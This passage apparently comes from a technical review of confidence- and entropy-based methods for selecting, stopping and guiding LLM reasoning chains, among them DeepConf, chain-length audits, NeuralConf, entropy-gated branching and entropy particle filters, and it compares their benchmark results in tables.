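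Suppose 40% of the chains give the correct answer and 60% give the same wrong answer. Both groups' confidence scores are normally distributed with the same spread, but the correct chains average half a standard deviation higher, so the AUROC is only 0.64. Keeping the top 10% of all chains makes about 61% of the remaining votes correct, and the correct answer wins. Keeping the top 90% raises the correct share only from 40% to 42%, and the wrong answer still wins.

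The same filter does equal damage when the wrong chains are more confident. If 60% of the chains are correct but the wrong ones average half a standard deviation higher in confidence, keeping only the most confident 10% cuts the correct share to 39%. A strict filter therefore amplifies any relation between confidence and correctness on a question, helpful or harmful.

### Scoring the weakest stretch of a chain

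DeepConf averages the token confidence C over a sliding window of n tokens, normally 2,048, that ends at position i:

G(i) = (1/n) Σ C(t), summed over the n tokens up to position i.

The window moves forward one token at a time, so neighbouring windows share almost all their tokens. Fu and colleagues derive three scores for a chain:

- The lowest-window score is the smallest G(i) anywhere in the chain.
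- The bottom-10% score is the average of the lowest tenth of the window values.
- The tail score is the average token confidence over the last 2,048 tokens.

Suppose a chain of 20,480 tokens has a token confidence of 16 everywhere except in one stretch of 2,048 tokens, where it falls to 11. Its average confidence is 15.5, the same as a chain that stays at 15.5 throughout, but its lowest-window score is 11, while the other chain's is 15.5.

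Fu and colleagues argue that reasoning breaks down in these low-confidence stretches, often around words such as "wait" and "however". They chose the tail score because the final steps determine the answer and because long chains often get worse toward the end.

After all the chains finish, DeepConf ranks them by one of these scores, keeps either the top 10% or the top 90%, and takes a vote weighted by the same score. The user has to choose the score and the share to keep.

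### Gains and losses with 512 chains

Fu and colleagues tested five open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond and on four mathematics competitions with 30 problems each. They generated 4,096 complete chains per problem, drew 512 of them for each run and averaged the results of 64 runs. Keeping 10% of 512 chains leaves about 51 votes. In the table, DeepSeek-8B is a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek trained to imitate its larger R1 model, and BRUMO is a competition held at Brown University. The last row averages all 23 combinations of model and benchmark they tested.

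| Model and benchmark | Majority vote | Tail, top 90% | Tail, top 10% | Lowest window, top 10% | Whole-chain average, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 81.3% | 87.4% | 87.3% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6% | 82.7% | 75.7% | 77.9% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 85.3% | 86.8% | 89.4% | 90.1% | 93.2% |
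| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 97.8% | 99.9% | 98.0% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% | 92.0% | 80.3% |
| Average of 23 combinations | 83.0% | 83.3% | 84.5% | 84.4% | 83.9% |

Each problem on a 30-problem test is worth 3.3 percentage points, so DeepSeek-8B's rise from 69.6% to 83.9% on HMMT is about four more problems solved. GPT-OSS-120B gained about one problem on AIME and lost just over one on HMMT. Averaging over 64 runs removes most of the random variation from sampling the chains, but every run used the same 30 problems, so the averages don't measure how well the method would do on other problems.

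Nearly all of the improvement comes from discarding chains. When Fu and colleagues kept all 512 chains and weighted their votes by the tail score, average accuracy was 83.2%, compared with 83.0% for the plain majority vote.

The choice of score matters less than the argument for using windows suggests. Keeping the top 10% of chains by tail score was on average only about half a point more accurate than keeping the top 10% by whole-chain average. Most of that difference comes from GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT, where the whole-chain average was almost 13 points less accurate than the majority vote. Confidence at the start of a chain was a poor guide. When the researchers kept the 10% of chains with the most confident openings, average accuracy fell to 81.9%.

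Ranking chains by their lowest-window score and keeping the top 10% beat the majority vote in 12 of 20 mathematics settings and did worse in the other eight. The comparison uses the best accuracy each method reached with up to 512 chains. The changes in accuracy ranged from a gain of 9.4 points to a loss of 4.7 and averaged a gain of 1.2. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to problems on which the model is confident in a wrong answer. Keeping the top 90% was safer but never changed accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

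A user can't tell in advance whether the strict filter will help or hurt. For Qwen3-8B, it raised the majority vote's score by 6.6 points on AIME 2024 but lowered it by 4.7 points on AIME 2025, although the two tests come from the same competition one year apart.

### Stopping a chain before it finishes

The online version of DeepConf applies the lowest-window filter while the model is still writing:

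1. The model writes 16 complete warm-up chains for the question, and the program computes the lowest-window score of each.
2. The program sets a threshold that the top 10% of these chains would pass in the strict version, or the top 90% in the lenient version.
3. The model writes further chains. As soon as the current window of a chain falls below the threshold, the program stops that chain and gives it no vote.
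4. After each new chain, the program divides the weighted votes for the leading answer by all the weighted votes. If this share is at least 95%, it returns the leading answer. Otherwise it continues until it has used its budget, for example 512 chains.

The third step never stops a chain that the filter would have kept, because a chain's lowest-window score can't rise as the chain continues. Once the score drops below the threshold, it stays there. The threshold is less certain, because the strict version sets it from the top 10% of 16 warm-up chains, which is only one or two chains. One unusual warm-up chain can therefore change how many later chains are kept. In practice, though, using 8 or 32 warm-up chains instead of 16 usually changed accuracy by less than one point.

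The table compares the online version with a majority vote among 512 chains.

| Model and benchmark | Majority vote | Lenient version | Tokens saved | Strict version | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.8% | 70.0% | 24% | 77.6% | 64% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.5% | 82.8% | 28% | 78.1% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 63.4% | 63.6% | 19% | 64.5% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 97.0% | 56% | 97.9% | 85% |
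| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.8% | 93.0% | 32% | 92.0% | 76% |

Across all the mathematics tests, the strict version saved between 44% and 85% of the tokens. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B wrote about 10.8 million tokens per problem with majority voting and 1.6 million with the strict version.

Much of this saving comes from the 95% rule rather than from stopping chains that lose confidence. Fu and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024 with and without the 95% rule. The majority vote used 200 million tokens in total. Stopping low-confidence chains reduced this to 140 million in the strict version and 194 million in the lenient one. Adding the 95% rule reduced these totals to 66 million and 88 million. In the lenient version, stopping low-confidence chains alone saved only 3% of the tokens, while both rules together saved 56%.

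Confidence contributed more for DeepSeek-8B, where stopping chains in the strict version saved 52% to 57% without the 95% rule. The reported savings still overstate the contribution of confidence, because the majority vote used for comparison always ran all 512 chains, when it could also have stopped once its answers agreed.

### Results from other research groups

Other groups have tested DeepConf or its scores and usually found smaller gains. In *A Single Revision Step Improves Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran the strict online version on three 30-problem tests, with up to 256 chains per problem, 64 of them for warm-up.

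| Model | Rule | AIME 2025 | BRUMO 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Majority vote, 256 chains | 27 | 27 | 25 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Online DeepConf | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| DeepSeek model | Majority vote, 256 chains | 24 | 28 | 21 |
| DeepSeek model | Online DeepConf | 26 | 28 | 23 |

For GPT-OSS-120B, DeepConf solved one problem fewer in total than the majority vote but used far fewer tokens. For the DeepSeek model, it solved four more. These results need some caution because Zhang and colleagues describe high values of the token-confidence formula as a sign of uncertainty, whereas in DeepConf high values mean confidence. If their program followed that description, it discarded the more confident chains.

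Iwase and colleagues tested the scores more directly by computing AUROCs within each problem. For GPT-OSS-120B, the tail score's AUROC ranged from 0.57 on olympiad science problems to 0.73 on the February 2026 HMMT, while the bottom-10% score's ranged from 0.49 to 0.64. Across 20 combinations of five models and four benchmarks, the tail score ranked chains better than the bottom-10% score in 19 and better than self-certainty over the whole chain in 18. These results support focusing on the end of the chain.

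However, the tail score was worse than chance in six combinations, four of them with Ministral3-14B, so a strict filter would tend to remove that model's correct chains first. On the science problems, a single GPT-OSS-120B chain was right only about a third of the time, so better selection could have helped a great deal, but the tail scores of right and wrong chains overlapped almost completely.

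*Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) found a similar difference between models when it rated the quality of the written reasoning instead of the accuracy of the answers. Narrowing the selection from the most confident half of the chains to the most confident tenth raised the average rating from 85.7 to 88.5 for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. For Phi-4-Reasoning, the same change lowered the average from 81.5 to 69.7.

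Gains were also small outside long mathematical reasoning. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) tried several versions of DeepConf on WebArena-Lite, a set of web-browsing tasks. The best version succeeded on 43.8% of tasks, compared with 43.2% for the majority vote. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, 2026) used DeepConf as a baseline with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. On GSM8K with eight chains, DeepConf raised accuracy from 31.6% to 33.4%. A plain majority vote reached 41.3% when the sampling temperature was lowered from 1 to 0.6.

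### Chain length as a rival score

Wrong chains tend to be longer than correct ones. *U-Space* (2026) compared them on four benchmarks, pooling three models, and found that the median wrong chain was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, although the lengths overlapped substantially. If a confidence score mostly reflects length, a program could replace it with a token count, which doesn't require access to probabilities.

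*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) tested this in an October audit of DeepConf. The audit used 8,000 chains from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, with 16 chains for each of 200 MATH-500 problems and 300 GSM8K problems. Mallappa measured AUROC within each problem and left out chains that reached the 8,192-token limit without an answer, since those can be rejected without a score.

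To find out what the lowest-window score adds beyond chain length, Mallappa first subtracted each problem's average from both the score and the logarithm of the length, then fitted a straight line to predict the score from the length. The length-removed score is the part of the score that the line didn't predict.

| Ranking | AUROC on MATH-500 | AUROC on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest chain first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
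| Lowest-window score | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest-window score, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Ranking chains by shortness was clearly better than ranking them by the confidence score on MATH-500, where the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.019 to 0.257, and about equally good on GSM8K. With the effect of length removed, the confidence score was no better than chance on either benchmark. Shortness also matched or beat every other confidence score in the audit, including the tail score and the average over the whole chain.

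Even if a score performs at chance after removing length, it may measure more than length. An uncertain model may produce more hesitation words such as "Wait", which lower its confidence and make the chain longer. Removing length would then remove some real information about uncertainty. Mallappa found some evidence for this. Token confidence fell sharply at hesitation words and took about 50 tokens to recover. The drop looked the same in correct and incorrect chains, but incorrect chains on GSM8K contained 7.7 of these words per thousand tokens, compared with 6.9 in correct ones.

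For choosing among chains, however, the cause matters less than whether the confidence score improves on a token count, and in these data it did not. One feature was still slightly informative after accounting for length. Incorrect chains had slightly more rapid changes in confidence from one token to the next, and a score based on this had an AUROC of about 0.55 on both benchmarks. Adding that score to the length ranking did not improve it.

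Length also has weaknesses as a score. Althoubi found that it predicted correctness on MATH-500 with an AUROC between 0.838 and 0.929 for all eight models, equally well for those with and without reasoning training, but these high values may partly reflect differences in difficulty between questions. When Althoubi applied a length score fitted on one benchmark to another, its AUROC fell by between 0.079 and 0.220 in every model, a larger drop than for any other score in the study.

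### Why the lowest window falls as a chain grows

The lowest-window score depends on length partly because a longer chain has more windows, and each is another chance for a low value. Suppose each separate stretch of 2,048 tokens independently has a 10% chance of falling below some threshold, whether or not the answer is right. A chain with ten stretches then has a 65% chance of falling below the threshold at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65), compared with 10% for a chain with one.

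Averaging over a long window would nearly eliminate this effect if the tokens' confidence values were independent. The average of 2,048 independent values has a standard deviation about 45 times smaller than that of a single value, because √2,048 ≈ 45. All the windows would then have almost the same average, and the minimum would hardly change as the chain grew.

Real token confidence, however, drifts slowly, staying somewhat high or low for hundreds or thousands of tokens, so averaging over a window of 2,048 tokens doesn't remove the drift. Mallappa measured this with a power spectrum, which shows how much of the variation comes from slow changes and how much from fast ones. Most of the variation was slow, in a pattern close to 1/f noise, in which a component's strength is inversely proportional to its frequency.

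To separate the effect of length from differences between chains, Mallappa took chains with at least 6,144 tokens and recomputed the lowest-window score as more of each chain became visible. Mallappa compared each chain with two artificial versions of it. One had the same confidence values in random order, which removes the slow drift. The other kept the same mix of slow and fast changes but placed the rises and falls at random.

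| Version of the chain | Fall in the lowest-window score from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.74 |
| Tokens in random order | 0.15 |
| Same spectrum, random timing | 1.10 |

Random drift with the same spectrum produced an even larger fall in scores than the real chains did, so a breakdown in reasoning isn't needed to explain why longer chains get lower scores. Among correct MATH-500 chains, length had a rank correlation of −0.50 with the lowest-window score but only −0.08 with the average over the whole chain.

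This helps explain an apparent conflict with Kang and colleagues, who reported that self-certainty hardly varies with response length. Self-certainty is an average, so it doesn't fall merely because there are more tokens to choose from. Kang and colleagues also tested a different model. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise found no consistent relation between changes in reasoning length and changes in confidence.

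A chain's average score can still depend on its length. Among correct chains on GSM8K, Mallappa found a correlation of −0.50 between length and the whole-chain average. Three quarters of the answered GSM8K chains were shorter than 2,048 tokens, so they had only one window, and their lowest-window score was the same as their whole-chain average.

The tail score isn't a minimum either, so having more windows doesn't lower it. This effect therefore can't explain DeepConf's large gains with the tail score, although shorter chains may still have more confident endings. Fu and colleagues compared many confidence scores but didn't include a ranking by length, which would have shown how much of the gain a token count could provide.

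### Early stopping compared with fewer chains

Mallappa also tested whether filtering and early stopping improve the final answer. Using any score to keep between 6% and 75% of the answered chains gave accuracies of 89.0% to 92.0% on MATH-500 and 87.7% to 93.3% on GSM8K. A vote among all 16 chains reached 92.0% on MATH-500 and 91.0% on GSM8K. MATH-500 offered almost no room for improvement, because coverage (the share of problems that at least one chain solved) was only 92.5%, one problem more than the vote solved. On GSM8K coverage was 98.0%, but no score improved accuracy consistently across the shares kept.

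For early stopping, four warm-up chains ran to the end, and a program watched the other 12. The audit included the moving-average threshold from DeepConf and CUSUM, a standard statistical test for a lasting drop in a noisy signal. CUSUM keeps a running total

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) − z(t) − κ),

where z(t) is the token's confidence relative to the warm-up average, in standard deviations, and κ is a small allowance for normal variation. The total grows while confidence stays low and returns to zero when it recovers. The program stops the chain when the total passes a limit.

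Neither method beat sampling fewer chains, the simplest way to save tokens. With half the tokens of 16 full chains, sampling fewer chains gave 90.0% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 88.4% for the best stopping rule. With 70% of the tokens, accuracy was 90.8% for fewer chains, 89.4% for CUSUM and 88.7% for the 2,048-token window. On GSM8K, all methods were within 0.6 points of each other, or about two problems. A stopped chain uses tokens without adding a vote, so a stopping rule has to identify wrong chains well enough to make up for the wasted tokens.

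Mallappa acknowledges the audit's limits. It covers one small model at one temperature, on two benchmarks that are easier than the competitions used to test DeepConf. Only 31 MATH-500 problems and 96 GSM8K problems had both correct and incorrect answers to compare, and the study can't detect differences in accuracy below about one point. Larger models write longer chains on harder problems, where length and correctness may be related differently. Although the results therefore don't show that DeepConf fails in the setting where Fu and colleagues reported its gains, they show that it needs to be compared with a length ranking and a smaller sample. Neither comparison requires new chains when a pool of finished ones already exists.

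### Learning from the whole course of confidence

A fixed score such as the tail average requires choosing in advance which part of a chain matters. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) instead trained a small neural network, NeuralConf, to give each chain a score between 0 and 1 based on its sequence of confidence values. The network receives up to 2,048 values from the end of the chain, but not the question, the text or the answer. The scores then weight the chains' votes.

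Training requires chains with known outcomes. Liu and colleagues used 600 labelled questions from each benchmark for training, 300 for validation and 300 for testing. For each question, they used 128 chains from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model that Mallappa audited. Their MMLU questions covered college and high-school science and mathematics.

| Rule, 128 chains | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
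| Majority vote | 93.3% | 94.7% | 81.7% |
| Tail score, top 90% | 93.7% | 94.7% | 82.0% |
| Tail score, top 10% | 92.3% | 93.7% | 74.7% |
| Bottom-10% score, top 10% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| NeuralConf | 94.1% | 94.9% | 82.4% |

NeuralConf was the most accurate rule on all three benchmarks, but it answered only about one or two more of the 300 questions correctly than the majority vote did. Keeping the top 10% of chains by either DeepConf score was less accurate than the majority vote on all three benchmarks, and seven to eight points less accurate on MMLU.

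Liu and colleagues attribute this loss to the smaller sample, since keeping ten percent of 128 chains leaves about 13 votes, compared with 51 in the DeepConf experiments. They therefore don't treat the result as evidence against filtering in general. A vote among 13 randomly chosen chains would show how much of the loss comes from having fewer votes and how much from removing the wrong chains.

To locate the useful information, Liu and colleagues also gave the network short windows of 64 tokens from different parts of each chain. Windows near the end generally distinguished correct chains from incorrect ones better than earlier windows did, which agrees with the tests by Iwase and colleagues, where the tail score had an advantage. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) also found that how uncertainty changes along a chain predicts correctness, even though uncertainty falls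 in a similar way in correct and incorrect chains.

These results show that confidence contains more information than a single average captures, but extracting it took labelled examples. This makes NeuralConf more like a very small reward model than a score that needs no training. Liu and colleagues compared it with the majority vote and fixed confidence scores but not with chain length, so we don't know whether it beats ranking chains by length.

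### Deciding whether to draw another chain

A program can also save computation by using confidence to decide whether a vote is needed. It lets the model write one complete chain, estimates how likely the answer is to be right, and draws more chains only when that estimate is low. If it accepts the first answer on 75% of questions and draws nine more chains on the rest, it uses an average of 3.25 chains per question instead of ten.

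The program compares different questions when making this decision, so a score that reflects only each question's difficulty can be enough. Low token confidence and unusual length may therefore both be useful here.

In *Learning When to Sample*, Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to decide whether to sample more chains. After each sentence of a finished chain, their program computes the probability the model assigns to each answer option, the average token entropy of the sentence and the length of the text so far. It also records simple features of the wording, such as the number of hedging words. The network uses the whole sequence of measurements to estimate the probability that the answer is right. If this is below a threshold, the program draws up to ten chains and stops once enough of them agree.

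With GPT-OSS-20B on four multiple-choice benchmarks in medicine, mathematics and general knowledge, the method used 69% to 79% fewer tokens than a majority vote among ten chains, and 27% to 48% fewer than a vote that stops when the answers agree. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant.

Confidence was only part of the reason, since the wording was nearly as useful as the probabilities. When Xiong and colleagues trained the network on the numerical features alone, average accuracy was 81.8% with 884 tokens per question. Training on the wording alone gave the same accuracy with 911 tokens, and using both gave 82.0% with 805.

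The network learned from labelled medical questions and worked on the other benchmarks without retraining, but each benchmark needed 500 labelled questions to set its threshold. The thresholds ranged from 0.20 for the mathematics questions to 0.80 for general knowledge. Each language model also needed its own network. The savings were smaller for weaker models such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose confidence indicated less clearly whether an answer was right.

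## Using entropy to guide a chain while it is written

Early stopping only removes weak chains. A system that scores chains as the model writes them can also copy a promising one, or try several continuations from the same point.

A process reward model usually supplies these scores. In step-wise beam search, the system keeps K partial chains, known as beams. The language model writes W possible next steps for each beam, the reward model scores all K × W results, and the best K become the new beams. With K = 3 and W = 5, the reward model scores 15 candidates at every step. The system can instead use entropy for part of this work, by choosing where to branch, or for all of it, by also choosing which partial chains to keep.

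### Branching only where the model is uncertain

When the model is confident, five continuations of the same beam are likely to be nearly identical, and most of the computation is wasted. *Entropy-Gated Branching for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* (Li, Callanan and colleagues, 2025) therefore branches only where the entropy of the next token is above a threshold. The threshold is 2 bits (the entropy of four equally likely tokens) for AIME and finance-exam questions, and 1.5 bits for GSM8K and MATH-500.

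A beam with entropy below the threshold gets one candidate next step, and a beam above it gets W. If u of the K beams are uncertain, the pool contains K + (W − 1)u candidates, so with K = 3 and W = 5 it has between 3 and 15. The system removes exact duplicates, a trained process reward model with 7 billion parameters scores the rest, and the best three continue. The output is the beam with the highest reward score. Entropy only reduces the number of candidates to score. The method still needs the reward model, which is larger than four of the six language models in the tests.

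| Model and benchmark | One chain | Beam search | Entropy-gated branching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 41.80% | 47.60% | 52.40% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, GSM8K | 36.39% | 61.26% | 54.89% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 82.40% | 84.60% | 82.20% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 92.72% | 88.25% | 92.19% |

Entropy-gated branching was more accurate than beam search in 18 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, equally accurate in two and less accurate in ten, and it ran 37% faster. In the last row of the table, beam search was less accurate than a single chain, so the reward model's choices seem to have lowered accuracy. Gated branching relies on fewer of those choices, which may explain why its accuracy hardly fell.

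Li and colleagues found that 39 of 50 entropy spikes coincided with a flawed step, which supports using the gate. The gate can still miss errors, because a confident mistake has low entropy and so doesn't trigger a search for alternatives. It can also open unnecessarily. For example, an even choice between "so", "thus" and "therefore" has an entropy of 1.58 bits, enough to trigger branching on GSM8K. The duplicate filter wouldn't remove the resulting branches, because it compares exact tokens.

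### Guided by Gut: a tree search without a reward model

*Guided by Gut*, by Ghasemabadi, Mills and colleagues, also uses the model's own probabilities to choose between branches. Its confidence measure C is 1 divided by the step's perplexity, so unlike DeepConf's token confidence, it depends only on the probabilities of the sampled tokens. Each step's score is C + 0.5 N, where the novelty term N is the share of the step's tokens that haven't yet appeared in the reasoning. Suppose one candidate step has a confidence of 0.88 and 10% new tokens, and another has 0.82 and 30%. Their scores are 0.93 and 0.97, so the search keeps the second step despite its lower confidence.

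With a budget of 32 paths, the search grows 16 separate trees. In each tree, the model writes two candidates for the next step and the program keeps the one with the higher score, without comparing candidates across trees. When all the trees are finished, a vote weighted by confidence chooses the answer.

Before the search, Ghasemabadi and colleagues train the model to be less confident when it is wrong. They use reinforcement learning on 817 mathematics problems with known answers. The reward is 1 + C⁴ for a correct chain and 1 − 10C⁴ for an incorrect one, where C is confidence, now averaged over the chain's last steps. At a confidence of 0.95, these rewards are 1.8 and −7.1. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, this training lowered average confidence from 0.95 to 0.88 in incorrect responses and from 0.97 to 0.95 in correct ones. These averages pool different questions, so they don't measure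 how well confidence separates correct from incorrect answers to the same question.

On AIME 2024, the search scored 58.9% with the trained 1.5B model and 32 paths, compared with 52.2% for a majority vote among 32 chains. Without the training, the search scored 54.5%, so most of the gain came from training, which needed labelled problems. Training that rewarded only correctness gave 54.9%. With the 7B model, the search scored 71.7% and the vote 72.2%, but the search used about half the memory for stored context.

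For the comparison with process reward models, Ghasemabadi and colleagues left out the training and ran the same tree search on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct with 32 paths, changing only the source of the scores.

| Source of the scores | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 | Minutes per question | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd reward model, 7B | 60.0% | 81.1% | 1.5 | 23 GB |
| RLHFlow reward model, 8B | 61.7% | 80.7% | 1.6 | 25 GB |
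| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | 63.3% | 82.0% | 1.5 | 23 GB |
| Confidence and novelty | 65.0% | 80.0% | 0.2 | 5 GB |

AMC 2023, a high-school competition, has only 40 questions here, so confidence's lead over the best reward model is less than one question. On MATH-500, the best reward model solved ten more questions than confidence did. Confidence was therefore about as accurate, with much less computation.

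In *ThinkBooster*, Smirnov, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap. They ran beam search with five beams on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct for mathematics, and with three beams on Qwen3-8B for HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks. The reward model was again Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

| Method | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | GaoKao 2023 | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 83.2% | 39.3% | 68.6% | 79.3% |
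| Majority vote, 8 chains | 86.4% | 44.7% | 72.4% | not possible |
| Beam search by entropy | 83.7% | 39.8% | 67.7% | 84.1% |
| Beam search by perplexity | 84.6% | 42.2% | 70.4% | 81.9% |
| Beam search by reward model | 87.2% | 47.6% | 75.6% | 84.8% |

In mathematics, searching by entropy was hardly better than writing one chain and less accurate than a vote among eight chains, even though it took about nine times as much computation on MATH-500. The choice of measure doesn't explain the disagreement with Guided by Gut, because perplexity, which ranks steps exactly as that method's confidence does, also did clearly worse than the reward model. The separate trees and the novelty term may explain some of the disagreement, but the models and settings differ too.

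On HumanEval+, entropy did about as well as the reward model, which was trained on mathematics. Smirnov and colleagues also tested MUR, a method that draws extra candidates only at uncertain steps. MUR scored 88.8% on HumanEval+ when it used entropy to choose among the candidates and 82.1% when it used the reward model.

### The intrinsic particle filter

A particle filter works across all the partial chains, copying those with high weights and dropping those with low weights, whereas the two previous methods branch from the same partial chain. The weights usually come from a process reward model. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reward with entropy. The paper also ranks finished chains by entropy, as a separate method.

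The filter starts with N copies of the question and equal weights. The model adds 128 tokens to each copy, and the program summarises the entropy of those tokens as a single number H. The update rule is

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−H),

so lower entropy means a larger weight. To keep one chain from dominating, the program standardises H across the N chains. It subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation to get z, then sets the weights to softmax(−z). Finally, it draws N chains in proportion to the weights, and the model continues from those. The output is a set of N finished chains, from which a vote or another rule can choose.

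The normalisation equation in the paper's main text is missing a minus sign, so as written it gives the most uncertain chain the largest weight. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the minus sign appears in the paper's pseudocode and in a later equation for the filter's target distribution.

Suppose three partial chains start with equal weights, and their latest tokens have entropies of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.294.

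| Partial chain | H | z | Weight, softmax(−z) | Expected copies | Weight without the minus sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −1.02 | 0.625 | 1.88 | 0.073 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.34 | 0.317 | 0.95 | 0.143 |
| C | 0.9 | 1.36 | 0.058 | 0.17 | 0.784 |

Giannone and colleagues use systematic resampling, which starts at a random point and picks chains at evenly spaced points along the cumulative weights. Here it returns two copies of A and one of B 83% of the time. The copies of A share everything written so far and can differ only in what the model writes next.

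Standardising the entropies also removes the size of the differences between them. With entropies of 0.20, 0.22 and 0.27, the three chains would get the same weights as in the table, although the model is almost equally sure of all three. A negligible difference in entropy can therefore determine which chains survive.

The pseudocode resamples after every step, but according to the paper's timing analysis, resampling happens at only about 22% of steps, when the effective number of chains, 1 / Σ w², falls below N/2. In the example, the effective number is 2.02 and N/2 is 1.5, so this rule would keep all three chains and carry their weights into the next step.

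Giannone and colleagues tested the filter with 16 chains on the hardest quarter of the AIME problems from each of three years, averaging ten runs. They don't name the model in the results table, but their other AIME tests mainly used Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

| Hardest quarter of | Pass@1, independent chains | Pass@1, filter | Majority vote, independent chains | Majority vote, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
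| AIME 2024 | 17.0% | 22.8% | 21.4% | 28.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 4.9% | 8.3% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| AIME 2026 | 5.6% | 14.7% | 3.6% | 17.9% |

Pass@1 rose by 6.1 percentage points on average. The largest gain in the vote, 14.3 points, is about one problem, since a quarter of a 30-problem test is seven or eight problems. Filtering used about as many tokens as 16 independent chains but took twice as long, 68 seconds per problem instead of 33, mainly because the software running the model is less efficient when it generates text in bursts of 128 tokens. The chains also have to wait for one another at every step. In 68 seconds the model could have written 32 independent chains, which wouldn't raise pass@1 but could improve the vote.

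The filter also helped on a task where answers can't be chosen by vote. A larger model graded responses to 100 medical conversations from HealthBench-Hard against doctors' criteria. The filter raised MedGemma-4B's average score by 8.7% relative to a single response, while choosing the finished response with the lowest entropy lowered it by 1.5%.

To avoid running the filter on easy questions, Giannone and colleagues suggest sampling ordinary chains first and using the filter only if their average entropy is unusually high. In a test on AIME 2026, where a problem counted as hard if at most two of 32 chains solved it, this rule flagged only hard problems but found just 59% of them.

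### Preferring tokens that settle late

All the entropies so far come from the network's final output. A language model computes that output in a series of layers (Qwen2.5-Math-7B has 28). A technique called the logit lens applies the model's output step to an earlier layer, which gives the next-token distribution the model would produce if it stopped there. This distribution's entropy usually starts high and falls in later layers.

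In *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*, Meng, Xie and Chen (2026) check seven of a model's layers and say that a token settles at the first one where its entropy is at most 0.25 nats. A chain's collapse depth, D, is the average layer at which its tokens settle, divided by the model's total number of layers. If three tokens settle at layers 12, 20 and 28 of 28, D is 0.71. Tokens settled later in models trained by reinforcement learning to reason than in the models they came from, which suggested that tokens might also settle later in the better chains from a single model.

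The method samples chains x with probability proportional to

p(x)⁴ × exp(5D(x)),

where p(x) is the probability of the whole chain. The fourth power makes a chain that is twice as probable 16 times as likely to be chosen, a technique known as power sampling. No program can compute this distribution directly, so the method keeps one current chain and repeatedly tries to improve it. It picks a random position, has the model rewrite everything after that point, and compares the two versions. It accepts the rewrite with a probability that depends on the ratio of their target values, corrected for how likely the model was to propose each version. After up to 160 such attempts, it returns the current chain.

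This preference for late settling is compatible with the usual preference for confident chains. The main term still favors chains with high probability at the final output, and a token can settle late and still end with low entropy. A chain gets credit when the network took many layers to reach that certainty. Kong and colleagues' consilience score also treats early certainty as a warning sign, but there "early" means near the beginning of the text rather than in the early layers. The particle filter, by contrast, rewards certainty from the first 128 tokens onward.

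The depth term is designed to have a small effect. D lies between 0 and 1, so it can outweigh a difference of at most 1.25 nats in a chain's log-probability, and whole chains often differ by far more. D also predicts correctness only weakly. Among 8,000 chains from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, accuracy rose from 17% in the group with the lowest D to 41% in the group with the highest, but the AUROC was only about 0.6. Some of the rise in accuracy may reflect differences between questions. Predictable words settle early, so D may also partly measure how little of a chain is repetition or routine phrasing.

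| Method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | DeepMind500 | HumanEval | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 by log-probability | 68.4% | 46.5% | 51.2% | 34.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.4% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Power-SMC, a faster power sampler | 76.2% | 60.1% | 61.2% | 41.3% |
| Power sampling with the depth term | 76.7% | 61.9% | 61.8% | 42.6% |

Adding the depth term raised accuracy in all 12 combinations of three models and four benchmarks, with a median gain of about four points. It took 8.8% more time on MATH-500. The lead over Power-SMC, which doesn't use the layers, was much smaller. On MATH-500 it was half a point, well within the statistical error of about 1.9 points.

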